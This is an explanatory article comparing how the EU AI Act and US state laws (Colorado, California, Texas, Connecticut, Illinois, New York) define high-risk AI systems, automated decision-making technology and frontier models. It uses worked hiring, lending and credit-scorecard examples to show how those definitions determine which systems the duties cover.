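# How AI laws define high-risk systems and consequential decisions

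## What a scope definition does in an AI law

A law's scope definition determines which systems, uses or companies its duties apply to. Most duties in artificial intelligence (AI) laws, such as testing a system, documenting it or telling people about it, apply only to those that meet the definition. The key term is "high-risk AI systems" in the European Union's AI Act and "consequential decisions" in Colorado's new statute, while California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of "frontier models". Two laws with identical duties can have very different effects if one applies to ten thousand employers and the other to five laboratories.

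A scope definition determines whether an AI law applies to a particular system, such as software that ranks job applicants. Suppose a warehouse company in Denver receives 400 applications in January 2027. A program bought from a vendor scores and sorts them, and a recruiter reads only the top 40. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) applies to "covered" automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is software that processes personal data and whose output materially influences a consequential decision about a person. The program meets this definition because the statute includes employment in its list of areas and names ranking as a form of influence.

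As a result, the vendor must give the company a description of the program's intended uses, its known harmful uses and limitations, the categories of data used to train it, and instructions for monitoring and human review. The company must notify applicants that it uses such a program, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must explain in plain language the program's role in the decision. The applicant can have wrong personal data corrected and can ask for a human to reconsider the decision, which the company must offer as far as is "commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and may not default to the program's output. Both firms must keep records for three years.

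If the company instead uses the program only to summarise each application, and the recruiter reads all 400, none of the duties in the last paragraph apply, including the vendor's. The statute excludes tools that only summarise, organise or present information for human review. Colorado's ordinary anti-discrimination law still protects applicants, but nobody has to tell them that software was used.

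A scope definition classifies companies as well as software. In US state laws, the vendor is the developer, and the warehouse company, which uses the system, is the deployer. EU law calls the party that builds a system or puts it on the market the provider. If the Denver company had written the program for its own internal use, it would be a deployer in Colorado but not a developer. A business can also become a developer by deliberately altering an ordinary program so that the law covers it. Similarly, under the amended EU text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company that turns an existing system into a high-risk one replaces the original provider. The original provider still owes that company documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

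### The parts of a definition

Colorado's operative term is only two words long, but its drafters had to settle six separate matters, and drafters elsewhere face the same six.

A scope definition should start from a threat model, which is an account of what harm legislators fear, who or what causes it, and how. Colorado's threat model is roughly that a person loses a job, a loan or a home because an automated output was wrong or unfair, and never learns why. Statutes rarely set out a threat model in full, so readers usually have to infer it from the uses they list and the duties they impose.

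Next, drafters choose which software the law covers. Colorado's law covers almost any computation on personal data that helps someone reach a judgment about an individual, but excludes calculators, spell-checkers, firewalls and spreadsheets that involve no machine learning. Drafters separately choose which uses the law covers. Colorado lists seven areas: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services.

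Another rule, the contribution test, sets how much a system must contribute to a decision before the law applies. Laws that look similar can differ on this test. The law firm ZwillGen points out that California's privacy regulations exclude systems whose outputs receive meaningful human review from their definition of automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), while Colorado's statute has no such blanket exclusion. If a recruiter meaningfully reviews a ranking program's output, the program could fall outside California's rules but inside Colorado's. ZwillGen adds that a Colorado company might still argue that the statute doesn't apply if a person checks every output against the inputs and exercises independent judgment.

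Some exceptions remove tasks that hardly matter from a law's scope, such as routine scheduling, while others remove activities that can hurt people but that legislators chose not to regulate. Colorado exempts fraud prevention, for example, although a mistaken fraud alert can cause someone to lose a bank account.

AI laws also differ in who decides whether a system is in scope. In Colorado, the attorney general has sole authority to enforce the statute and may issue rules clarifying "materially influence", with presumptions and worked examples. EU law leaves more to the provider. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, whether a system has a safety function depends on its intended purpose, which the provider determines.

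A program comes under the Colorado duties only if it processes personal data, serves a listed area, influences the outcome enough and falls under no exception. One narrowly worded condition can therefore exclude a program that meets all the others. Colorado's employment heading, for example, covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship. A delivery platform could use the warehouse company's software to rank self-employed couriers and have no duties to them under that heading.

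### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

A definition is over-inclusive when it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive when it misses harmful ones. Most definitions are both. Suppose employers in a state run 1,000 hiring programs, of which 100 wrongly screen out qualified people. A broad definition that covers any program handling applicants' data might include 805 harmless programs and miss 5 harmful ones. A narrow definition that covers only programs that reject applicants with no human involved might include just 20 harmless programs but miss 60 harmful ones.

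If compliance costs $10,000 a program, the broad definition costs employers $9 million and the narrow one $600,000. The extra $8.4 million covers 55 more harmful programs, at about $153,000 each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a faulty hiring program does and how much of it the duties would prevent. So judging a definition's breadth requires looking at the duties attached to it. A legislature can reasonably cover many harmless programs if it requires only a posted notice, but the same breadth becomes expensive if it requires a yearly audit.

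The example also makes the narrow definition look better than it is, because it assumes employers won't change their behaviour. Once the law is in force, an employer can have a recruiter click "approve" on each automated rejection. The program then falls outside the definition, even though the same applicants are still rejected.

The EU AI Act treats certain "safety components" of products as high-risk. According to the European Union's 2026 regulation, the original definition of that term risked making the high-risk class broader than the Act's approach justified. The new text excludes systems that serve only convenience, performance or similar ends unrelated to safety. To avoid excluding too much, it still counts a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

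### Two families of law

Illinois's new frontier statute, SB 315, would not cover the Denver hiring program, even if the program's rankings were unfair. (Illinois deals with AI in hiring separately, through its Human Rights Act.) SB 315 applies to developers of frontier models, which are foundation models (large models on which other products can be built) trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The statute also addresses much larger harms than unfair hiring. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines "catastrophic risk" to include a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Davis Wright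 Tremaine found this definition virtually identical to those of California and New York.

AI laws fall into two broad families. One regulates uses of AI in decisions about people or in products where safety is at stake. The other regulates the most capable models because of the catastrophes they might cause. *The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025), a Future of Privacy Forum survey of 210 bills in 42 US states, makes a similar distinction. It links the first kind of bill to the view that risk comes more from how people use a system than from the technology itself, which is why these bills often place duties on deployers. Frontier bills place them on developers. Bills on high-risk AI or automated decision-making technology (ADMT) made up 11 percent of the total and frontier or foundation-model bills about 3 percent, yet no state enacted a new free-standing high-risk law in 2025.

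Both families of laws can apply to one product. If the vendor builds its ranking program on a frontier model, the model's developer has duties under one law, and the vendor and the employer have duties under another. The two laws address different risks. A developer can comply fully with the Illinois statute without doing anything about unfair rankings, and an employer's notice to job applicants does not reduce the risk that a model could help someone build a weapon.

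Some statutes contain both kinds of rule. The EU AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and go into many products. Connecticut's 2026 act covers both employment tools and frontier-model developers, as well as chatbots and much else, according to Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026). Texas HB 149 fits neither kind well because it has no high-risk category and mainly bans particular practices, several of them only where the developer or deployer intended the harm.

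### The laws and their status

Two of these laws changed so much in 2026 that older accounts of them are misleading. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024, then postponed it from February to June 2026 after industry objections to its scope and feasibility (Cooley, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, so the 2024 act (Morrison Foerster, 2026) will never take effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay the replacement's start date.

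With its technical standards running late, the EU postponed its high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes employment, education and credit assessment (National Law Review, 2026). The rules will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2028. The delay does not affect the Act's bans on certain practices or its duties for general-purpose models, both of which already apply, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026).

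| Law | Operative term | Status | Main duties start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as amended | High-risk AI system | In force; amended July 2026 | 2 December 2027 (listed uses); 2 August 2028 (products) |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (2024) | High-risk AI system | Replaced in May 2026 | Never |
| Colorado SB 26-189 (2026) | Covered ADMT | Enacted May 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| California privacy regulations | ADMT for a "significant decision" | In force | 1 January 2027 for ADMT |
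| New York City Local Law 144 | Automated employment decision tool | In force | Enforcement since 5 July 2023 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Automated employment-related decision technology | Enacted 2026 | In stages from 1 October 2026; employment systems deployed from 1 October 2027 |
| Texas HB 149 | Artificial intelligence system | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | High-risk AI system | Vetoed March 2025 | Never |
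| South Korea's AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | In force | 22 January 2026 |
| Brazil's PL 2338 | High-risk AI system | Bill; passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies | None set |
| California SB 53 | Frontier model | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier model | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier model | Signed July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

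Connecticut's approach is the most similar to Colorado's, but its employment rules are less demanding. They focus on disclosure and require no risk assessments, according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) of the law firm Holland & Knight. Other states have used their existing laws. Gluck and colleagues list Utah, which in 2025 limited some of its disclosure duties to "high-risk" conversations between consumers and AI, and New Jersey, which was drafting rules under its privacy act.

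A start date can narrow a law's scope as well as postpone it. Colorado's statute applies to decisions, so from its first day it covers a ranking program that an employer bought in 2024 and never altered. Connecticut's employment duties apply to systems deployed on or after 1 October 2027. The EU's high-risk rules also apply to systems. According to the Future of Life Institute's text, a system already on the market before the rules apply stays outside them unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private employer in the EU that keeps its old program unchanged may never come under the high-risk rules.

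## Which harm each law is written against

The EU, Colorado and Texas AI laws all cover software that rejects loan applications, but they target different harms. The EU AI Act targets harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Colorado's 2024 act targeted discrimination, intentional or not, while its 2026 replacement targets decisions that no one explains or reviews. Texas prohibits discrimination only when it is intentional. The Colorado and Texas laws do not address the mass-casualty harms covered by the frontier statutes, and the EU Act leaves those harms mainly to its separate rules for general-purpose models.

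An example shows how much the choice matters. A lender trains a model on ten years of its own repayment records and uses it to approve or reject personal loans. The model is not given applicants' ethnicity, and nobody at the company intends to disadvantage anyone. In one year, 8,000 people from group A and 2,000 from group B apply. The model rejects 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, partly because it relies on postcodes and gaps in employment, which differ between the groups. At group A's rate, it would have rejected 400 fewer people in group B.

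### The EU: health, safety and fundamental rights

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. It covers a very broad range of harms because it includes harm to fundamental rights, such as the rights to non-discrimination, data protection, free expression and a fair trial. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) points out that the Act also mentions risks to democracy, the rule of law and the environment.

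EU legislators made most of the risk judgments themselves, by listing high-risk uses in Annex III. Article 7 sets the test for adding a use to that list. The new use must fall within an area already listed, and its risk must equal or exceed that of the existing entries. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, the European Commission must take eleven criteria into account when it compares the risks:

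- (a) the system's intended purpose
- (b) how widely people use it or are likely to use it
- (c) the nature and amount of the data it processes, especially sensitive personal data
- (d) how autonomously it acts, and whether a person can override it
- (e) harm it has already caused, or significant concerns about such harm, for example in documented allegations
- (f) how intense the harm could be, and whether it could affect many people or fall disproportionately on one group
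- (g) how far people depend on the outcome, particularly if they cannot reasonably opt out
- (h) any imbalance of power between those people and the deployer, or vulnerability due to age, knowledge or economic circumstances, for example
- (i) how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome
- (j) the size and likelihood of the system's benefits
- (k) how far existing EU law already provides redress (other than damages) or prevents the risk

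Suppose lenders began using AI to decide which borrowers in arrears get more time to pay, and this use fell within a listed area. Borrowers could not opt out and would have far less power than the lender. Under criterion (i), an outcome that damages health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible, so the lender could not argue that its appeals process makes such harm easy to reverse. But the program might also help many borrowers keep their homes, and consumer-credit law might already prevent the worst outcomes. Article 7 assigns no weights to the criteria, so two careful officials could reach opposite conclusions about whether to add this use to the high-risk list.

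The loan-approval model needs no such assessment, because credit assessment is already on the list. Once the high-risk rules apply, a regulator would have to prove that the model is a listed system and that its provider failed in a duty. The most relevant duty, as the European Union's 2026 regulation describes it, is to establish practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that are likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to prohibited discrimination. The regulator would not need to prove intent, or even that discrimination had occurred. The gap in rejection rates would be evidence that the provider had not looked for bias or had not acted on what it found. But a provider that traced the gap to postcodes, reduced it and recorded why some of it remained might well comply, because the Act allows some remaining risk if it is acceptable. Anti-discrimination law would still apply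 separately.

### Measuring a risk to a fundamental right

Calling a level of risk "acceptable" implies that someone can measure it, but Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in any of the Commission's documents, from its 2021 impact assessment to its recent guidelines. Some legal scholars think that putting a number on a fundamental right is contradictory. Gasiola and colleagues disagree, but they show that "probability", "severity" and "combination" each have several reasonable interpretations.

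The probability of harm depends on whether one counts a single decision or a year of them. If each decision by the lending model has one chance in 10,000 of seriously violating somebody's rights, the chance of at least one violation over the year's 10,000 applications is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63 percent. The estimate also depends on the statistical method. A frequentist, who estimates probabilities from observed frequencies, may put the risk at zero if the records contain no violations, while a Bayesian, who starts from a prior estimate, would not. The frequentist approach therefore gives companies an incentive to collect little data.

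The severity of a harm has no obvious unit. Money can measure damage to property but not to free expression, and the Commission concluded that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. EU judges once awarded a man €400 because the Commission had unlawfully transferred his personal data, but that amount is little help in judging how serious other violations are. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms instead. Courts already do this when they decide that one right outweighs another in a particular case, and a ranking gradually emerges from repeated decisions.

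Ranking harms can establish that a wrongful arrest is worse than a wrongful loan refusal, but not how many refusals are as bad as one arrest. Without that number, nobody can multiply severity by probability or compare the result with compliance costs in euros, which are both steps in Gasiola and colleagues' method. They suggest adding a coarse scale, such as low, medium, high and very high, but someone still has to decide how far apart the levels are.

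The simplest way to combine the two components is expected risk:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of each harmful event and s(E) is its severity. A harm with severity 10 and a probability of 1 in 10 scores 1. So does a harm with severity 10,000 and a probability of 1 in 10,000, although most people would want regulators to treat them differently. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act implies a "severity-first" approach, in which severity is considered before probability. The Act bans police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, however rarely it causes harm. Annex III likewise lists uses with severe potential effects, and a provider can then argue that its system poses no significant risk.

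They also argue that the Act balances risk against a system's benefits and the cost of regulating it. Article 7(2) supports them on benefits, which criterion (j) lists as a factor separate from the probability or severity of harm. The article does not mention compliance costs.

Gasiola and colleagues mainly warn about "risk hacking", where a company chooses whichever interpretation puts its system in a lower risk class. The lender could treat its model's effects as thousands of separate refusals, each a minor inconvenience, or as one serious disadvantage to group B. They recommend requiring probability estimates under several interpretations, which would make such a choice easier to spot, but they propose no numerical thresholds and do not test the method on a real system.

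### Colorado: from preventing discrimination to explaining decisions

Colorado's 2024 act addressed a narrower range of harms. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) defined "algorithmic discrimination" as any condition in which using an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. These characteristics included race, age, disability, genetic information and limited proficiency in English, according to a markup of the act by the software trade group BSA (2024). Differential treatment means handling people differently because of their group, while differential impact means applying the same rule to everyone with worse results for one group, as the lending model does.

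The word "unlawful" limited the definition. A gap in rejection rates counted only if anti-discrimination law prohibited it, and US law often allows a business to defend such a gap by showing a legitimate need for the practice that caused it.

Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2024). To win a case against the lender under that duty, the attorney general would have had to show that the model was a high-risk system, that it created a risk of unlawful impact, and that the lender had not taken reasonable care. The lender's intent was irrelevant. A lender that had never compared rejection rates between groups would have been in a weak position, while one that had tested the model, removed postcodes and documented the reasons for the remaining gap would probably have had a good defence.

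Governor Polis signed the act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, Workforce Bulletin reported. Legislators removed its central duty when they replaced the act in 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) lists reasonable care, risk programmes and impact assessments among the eliminated requirements.

Under the new statute, the attorney general would have to prove that the lender failed to give a proper notice or explanation, or failed to offer required correction or human review. The gap between the groups would not be part of that case. For most violations the attorney general considers fixable, the lender would also have 60 days to fix the problem before a lawsuit.

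The new rights help one applicant at a time, but the harm in the example becomes visible only across thousands of applications. A rejected applicant from group B would learn what role the model played in their own case, but not how often it rejects each group. They could correct a wrong income figure, but not a prediction or score, because the Colorado General Assembly exempted those from the right to correction. The right therefore wouldn't help an applicant whose data are all accurate. A human reviewer would see only one applicant's file, where the rejection might look sensible.

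The new statute confirms that both developers and deployers can be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination law. Courts must divide fault between them. For example, a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or marketed it. Contracts cannot make one company pay for the other's discrimination. But the affirmative duty to prevent discrimination is gone, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The 2024 act gave the lender a legal reason to look for the gap in advance. Now someone else may have to discover it afterwards, without an impact assessment to start from.

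### Texas: from high-risk systems to intent

Texas legislators began with an approach close to Colorado's in 2024. Before the 2025 session, Representative Giovanni Capriglione released a draft regulating high-risk systems that could affect individual rights, according to Industry Insider. He filed a version as HB 1709 in December 2024. Fortune (2025) described the bill as largely concerned with stopping AI discrimination.

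The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to assess their systems every year and report discrimination when they discovered it. The bill's definition of algorithmic discrimination covered any unlawful discrimination that a deployed system "creates" and did not mention intent.

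In March 2025 Capriglione introduced a different bill under the same short title. That bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, already left out the high-risk category and included the intent test. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* dates the bill's final adoption to 22 June 2025.

| Matter | HB 1709 | HB 149 as introduced | HB 149 as enacted |
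|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Ban on intentional unlawful discrimination | Ban on intentional unlawful discrimination |
| Yearly impact assessment | Required of deployers | None | None |
| Manipulation | Ban covered harmful distortion of decisions as an "objective" or an "effect" | Ban on intentional incitement to harm or crime, and on intentional deceptive trade practices | Ban on intentional incitement to harm or crime |
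| Social scoring | Banned for everyone | Banned for government | Banned for government |
| Right to appeal a decision | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes | No |
| Time to fix a violation | 30 days | 60 days | 60 days |

The move from effects to intentions therefore went well beyond discrimination. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes the resulting obligations on companies as fewer and much narrower than those in Colorado's 2024 law. The enacted chapter, the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), retains one trace of the earlier approach. It presumes that a person used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", although no section now requires it.

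The Texas attorney general could penalise the lender only by proving that it developed or deployed the model intending to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. Under the statute, a disparate impact is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent. The gap could still support a case alongside other evidence, such as an email suggesting postcodes as a substitute for ethnicity. The example includes no such evidence, so the lender has not broken this law. The statute does not settle whether a lender would have the required intent if it discovered the gap in March but kept using the model until December.

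A federally insured bank has further protection because it counts as complying with the discrimination section if it follows all federal and state banking laws. The attorney general would have to find a breach of those laws before enforcing that section against the bank.

### The arguments over intent

The best argument for an intent test is that it gives companies certainty. A company knows its own purposes, but it cannot fully control who applies or how results differ between groups. Suppose every applicant to a lender has a 20 percent chance of rejection, and ten groups each send 20 applicants. By luck alone, any one group has about a 3 percent chance of a rejection rate of 40 percent or more, and the chance that at least one of the ten groups has such a rate is about 28 percent. A law that punished every large gap would catch some lenders that had treated everyone alike.

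Neither Colorado's 2024 act nor HB 1709 made a gap in outcomes between groups an offence in itself. Both required reasonable care, which a lender can take even if a large gap arises by chance. The risk of accidental violations is therefore a much stronger argument against strict liability than against those two texts. But "reasonable care" is vaguer than a ban on intentional discrimination, and a small company might spend a lot on legal advice to find out what it requires.

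The main argument against an intent test is that it misses most AI discrimination, because a model can learn a biased pattern from old records without anyone choosing it or, often, noticing it. The EU's duty to detect bias makes sense only if providers may not know the bias is there. The Texas provision also prohibits only discrimination that already violates state or federal law, though it adds a state enforcer, penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that cannot be fixed, and explicit coverage of developers. These additions may help against a company that deliberately builds a discriminatory system, but they do nothing about the lending model.

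Even deliberate discrimination would be hard to prove. The attorney general can demand information under the chapter only after a complaint, and the chapter doesn't require private lenders to tell applicants that they use AI. A rejected applicant may have no reason to suspect the model, let alone a bad motive. The attorney general can ask for the metrics a lender uses to evaluate its system, but the lender may never have compared its results across groups.

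Texas offers a defence to companies that discover a violation through testing, which should encourage some of them to test. The defence is less useful for discrimination, because testing can show a lender that its model rejects group B twice as often but not what anyone intended.

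## Which software and which decisions are covered

An AI law would not apply to the lender in the last example if its software did not count as AI or if lending did not count as a regulated use. Legislators define covered software and covered uses separately. The EU AI Act defines an AI system mainly by how it was built, while Colorado's 2026 statute defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) by what it does with personal data. The EU sets out regulated uses in a detailed, closed list, whereas US states name broad areas such as "housing".

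### The EU definition of an AI system

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the definition in Article 3(1) of the AI Act into seven elements.

| Element | The Commission's reading |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | Any hardware and software that computes, including quantum computers and even biological systems |
| Varying levels of autonomy | The system produces an output that no person controls or exactly specifies, even if a person types in the data |
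| May exhibit adaptiveness | Optional: a system that never learns after its release still qualifies |
| Explicit or implicit objectives | Goals that developers encoded, or that an observer can deduce from the system's behaviour |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Developers used machine learning, or logic- and knowledge-based techniques |
| Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Four broad types of output |
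| Can influence physical or virtual environments | Effects on objects, such as a robot arm, or on digital spaces and data flows |

Apart from inference, these elements exclude very little software. Ordinary payroll software, for example, runs on a machine, calculates each salary without a person specifying the answer, has an objective and changes bank balances. Whether software meets the definition therefore depends almost entirely on the inference requirement, which the Commission calls indispensable.

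The Commission applies the words "infers how to" to the building phase. A system meets this test if its developers used a technique that lets it work out how to get from inputs to outputs. Without that limit, "infers" could loosely describe any program that turns an input into an output. Recital 12 of the Act names two kinds of technique. In machine learning, a system learns from data, as a spam filter does from emails that people have labelled. In logic- and knowledge-based approaches, experts encode facts and rules, and the software reasons from them. The Commission's example is early diagnostic software, which drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms using doctors' encoded knowledge.

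The EU definition of an AI system covers more than machine learning, as the 2026 amendments confirm. The amended Article 10 in the Future of Life Institute's text has a separate rule for high-risk systems built without training a model. A new annex also gives symbolic AI and expert systems their own category for the bodies that will assess them.

Recital 12 excludes systems that merely execute rules defined solely by people. The Commission gives examples of software that falls outside the definition:

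- basic data processing, such as a database query that finds last month's customers, or a standard spreadsheet
- descriptive statistics, such as a chart of sales by region
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that searches through moves using a hand-written scoring rule
- simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average
- machine learning that only speeds up an established calculation, such as a weather simulation

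Some of these examples are hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidelines. The chess program works by search, yet the Commission also names search methods among the techniques that make software AI. An expert system consists of rules that people wrote, which sounds like the software recital 12 excludes. Presumably it differs because it combines its rules to reach conclusions nobody wrote down in advance. A system with 500 interlocking rules does that and a system with one rule does not, but the guidelines contain no test for a system with twelve. The exclusion for simple prediction depends instead on how well a system performs, and the Commission accepts that such systems may technically use machine learning.

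The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) observed that the definition of an AI system leaves many questions unanswered, although fines for banned practices can reach 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Whether software meets the definition makes no practical difference in most cases. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act, because their uses are neither banned, high-risk nor subject to transparency rules.

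### Colorado and California: computation about people

Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition, a technology is ADMT if it processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The output can be a prediction, recommendation, classification, ranking, score or "other information". The definition does not require inference, although Colorado's repealed 2024 act did, in words close to the EU's, and Texas's HB 149 still does.

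Such a wide definition would cover much office software, so Colorado's legislators excluded 14 technologies by name. The exclusions include databases, data storage, spam filters, web hosting and calculators. A spreadsheet without machine learning is excluded only if it also requires human analysis.

California's privacy regulations count a tool as automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making entirely or substantially, PYMNTS reported. The regulations also exclude some technologies, including calculators, firewalls and spreadsheets, but Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* notes that the exclusion applies only as long as they do not replace human decision-making.

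Colorado attached no such condition to "databases" or "calculators", so a company could try to present an automatic scoring tool as a feature of its database. The attorney general could answer that the exclusion covers the database and not scoring code that runs on it, but the text does not rule out the company's argument. California's approach is safer here because it depends on whether a product replaces a person, not on what the product is called.

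Neither state's definition uses the words "artificial intelligence". The California Privacy Protection Agency defined the term in its draft but deleted the definition as no longer necessary. One commenter worried that companies would then claim their algorithms were "actually AI and therefore exempt". The agency replied that its rules apply whenever a business uses ADMT for a significant decision, even if the ADMT uses AI.

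### One scorecard, built in two ways

A simple credit score shows how far apart these definitions are. Suppose a lender gives each applicant up to 100 points and automatically refuses anyone with fewer than 60:

- 40 points for an income of at least four times the monthly repayments
- 30 points for no missed payments in the last two years
- 20 points for two years in the same job
- 10 points for having savings

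An applicant has a good income and some savings but recently missed a payment and started a new job. The software gives the applicant a score of 50 and refuses the loan.

If a manager chose the points from experience, the scorecard is probably not an AI system under EU law, because people alone defined the rules and the software only adds up the points. In Colorado it is ADMT, because it processes personal data and its score decides the outcome. The applicant there would be entitled to an explanation.

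Now suppose the lender instead derives the points from ten years of repayment records, using logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b<sub>0</sub> + b<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b<sub>3</sub>x<sub>3</sub> + b<sub>4</sub>x<sub>4</sub>

Here p is the probability that an applicant repays, and each x is 1 if the applicant meets a condition and 0 otherwise. A computer finds the values of b that best fit the records. Suppose the four weights are 40, 30, 20 and 10 after rescaling and rounding. The new scorecard then treats every applicant exactly as the manager's did.

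The EU definition may now apply, because the weights came from labelled data, and the European Commission's guidelines describe learning from such data as a standard form of machine learning. However, the guidelines also mention "linear or logistic regression methods" in a passage on excluded systems. That passage could be read as excluding regression itself, or only software that speeds up such methods. The guidelines add that many years of established use may indicate mere "basic data processing", and lenders have used regression for decades. The narrower reading is more plausible, because the EU's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and excluding regression would remove many of the systems that entry seems meant to cover, but a lender could still argue for the broader reading.

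A law could reasonably treat the two scorecards differently, because learned weights can carry over past discrimination unnoticed, while someone can at least ask a manager why a steady job is worth 20 points. But points for job stability may disadvantage the same people however the lender chose them, and a refused applicant needs an explanation just as much in either case. Colorado's definition suits a law about unexplained decisions, while the EU's suits one about systems whose own developers may not fully understand how they behave.

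Colorado's definition of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) is narrower in one respect than the EU's definition of an AI system. Software that controls a water-treatment plant or traffic lights usually processes no personal data and makes no decision about an individual, so it is not ADMT, but it can still be an AI system under EU law.

### Regulated products in the EU

Under Article 6 of the AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the July 2026 amendments, give two conditions for the product route. First, the system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, which apply to products including toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars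 and aircraft. Second, the product must need a third-party conformity assessment, an independent check that it meets the legal requirements. A company cannot avoid this route by selling the AI separately from the product, as the Future of Life Institute's *Article 6* shows.

A system can qualify as a safety component because of its purpose or because of what happens if it fails. The Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy rather than to provide safety, but it is still a safety component if a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion or fire. AI that only schedules heating around a family's habits is not a safety component, because its failure would mean a cold house or a higher bill. The July 2026 amendments should not change either classification.

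Providers largely control the purpose test, but they have less control over the failure test, which depends on how the product behaves.

If the relevant law lets every manufacturer of a product certify the product's safety itself, the condition about outside assessment keeps AI in that product from being high-risk by this route, however much harm a failure would do. The 2026 amendments narrowed the condition further, so that a product no longer meets it if, for instance, it needs outside assessment only because of radio interference.

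The Act's main duties also no longer apply to every high-risk system. The amendments moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B, where cars and aircraft already were. AI in an industrial robot can still be high-risk, but the Act applies little more than its classification rule and some testing provisions to Section B products, so most protection has to come from the machinery rules. For products that remain in Section A, the Future of Life Institute's text of the Act requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 which duties can be limited because product law already protects people at least as well.

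### The closed list in Annex III

Annex III deals with uses. The version in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* has eight areas containing 25 entries:

- **Biometrics:** remote identification, categorising people by sensitive attributes, and emotion recognition
- **Critical infrastructure:** safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity
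- **Education:** admissions, grading, judging what level of education someone should receive, and detecting cheating in tests
- **Employment:** recruitment, including targeted job advertisements, and decisions about pay and other terms, promotion, dismissal, task allocation and performance
- **Essential services:** public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls and triage
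- **Law enforcement:** predicting who will become a victim or an offender, polygraphs, weighing evidence, and profiling during investigations
- **Migration:** polygraphs, assessing the risk that travellers pose, examining visa and asylum applications, and identifying people
- **Justice and democracy:** helping judges to research and apply the law, and influencing elections or votes

Each listed area, such as education, covers only the specific uses listed under it. The European Commission describes the list of uses as exhaustive, so a program that draws up a school's timetable is not high-risk, even though it falls within the education area.

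Small differences in wording exclude many systems. The credit entry covers only the creditworthiness of "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. The Commission treats sole traders as natural persons, but its draft excludes a system that scores an unincorporated business using only business data. It also excludes a bank's assessment of an owner who is backing their company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. The entry would therefore not protect a café owner whose company cannot borrow because software marked down her personal finances.

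The elections entry covers systems intended to influence how people vote, but it similarly excludes tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that organises a campaign's logistics.

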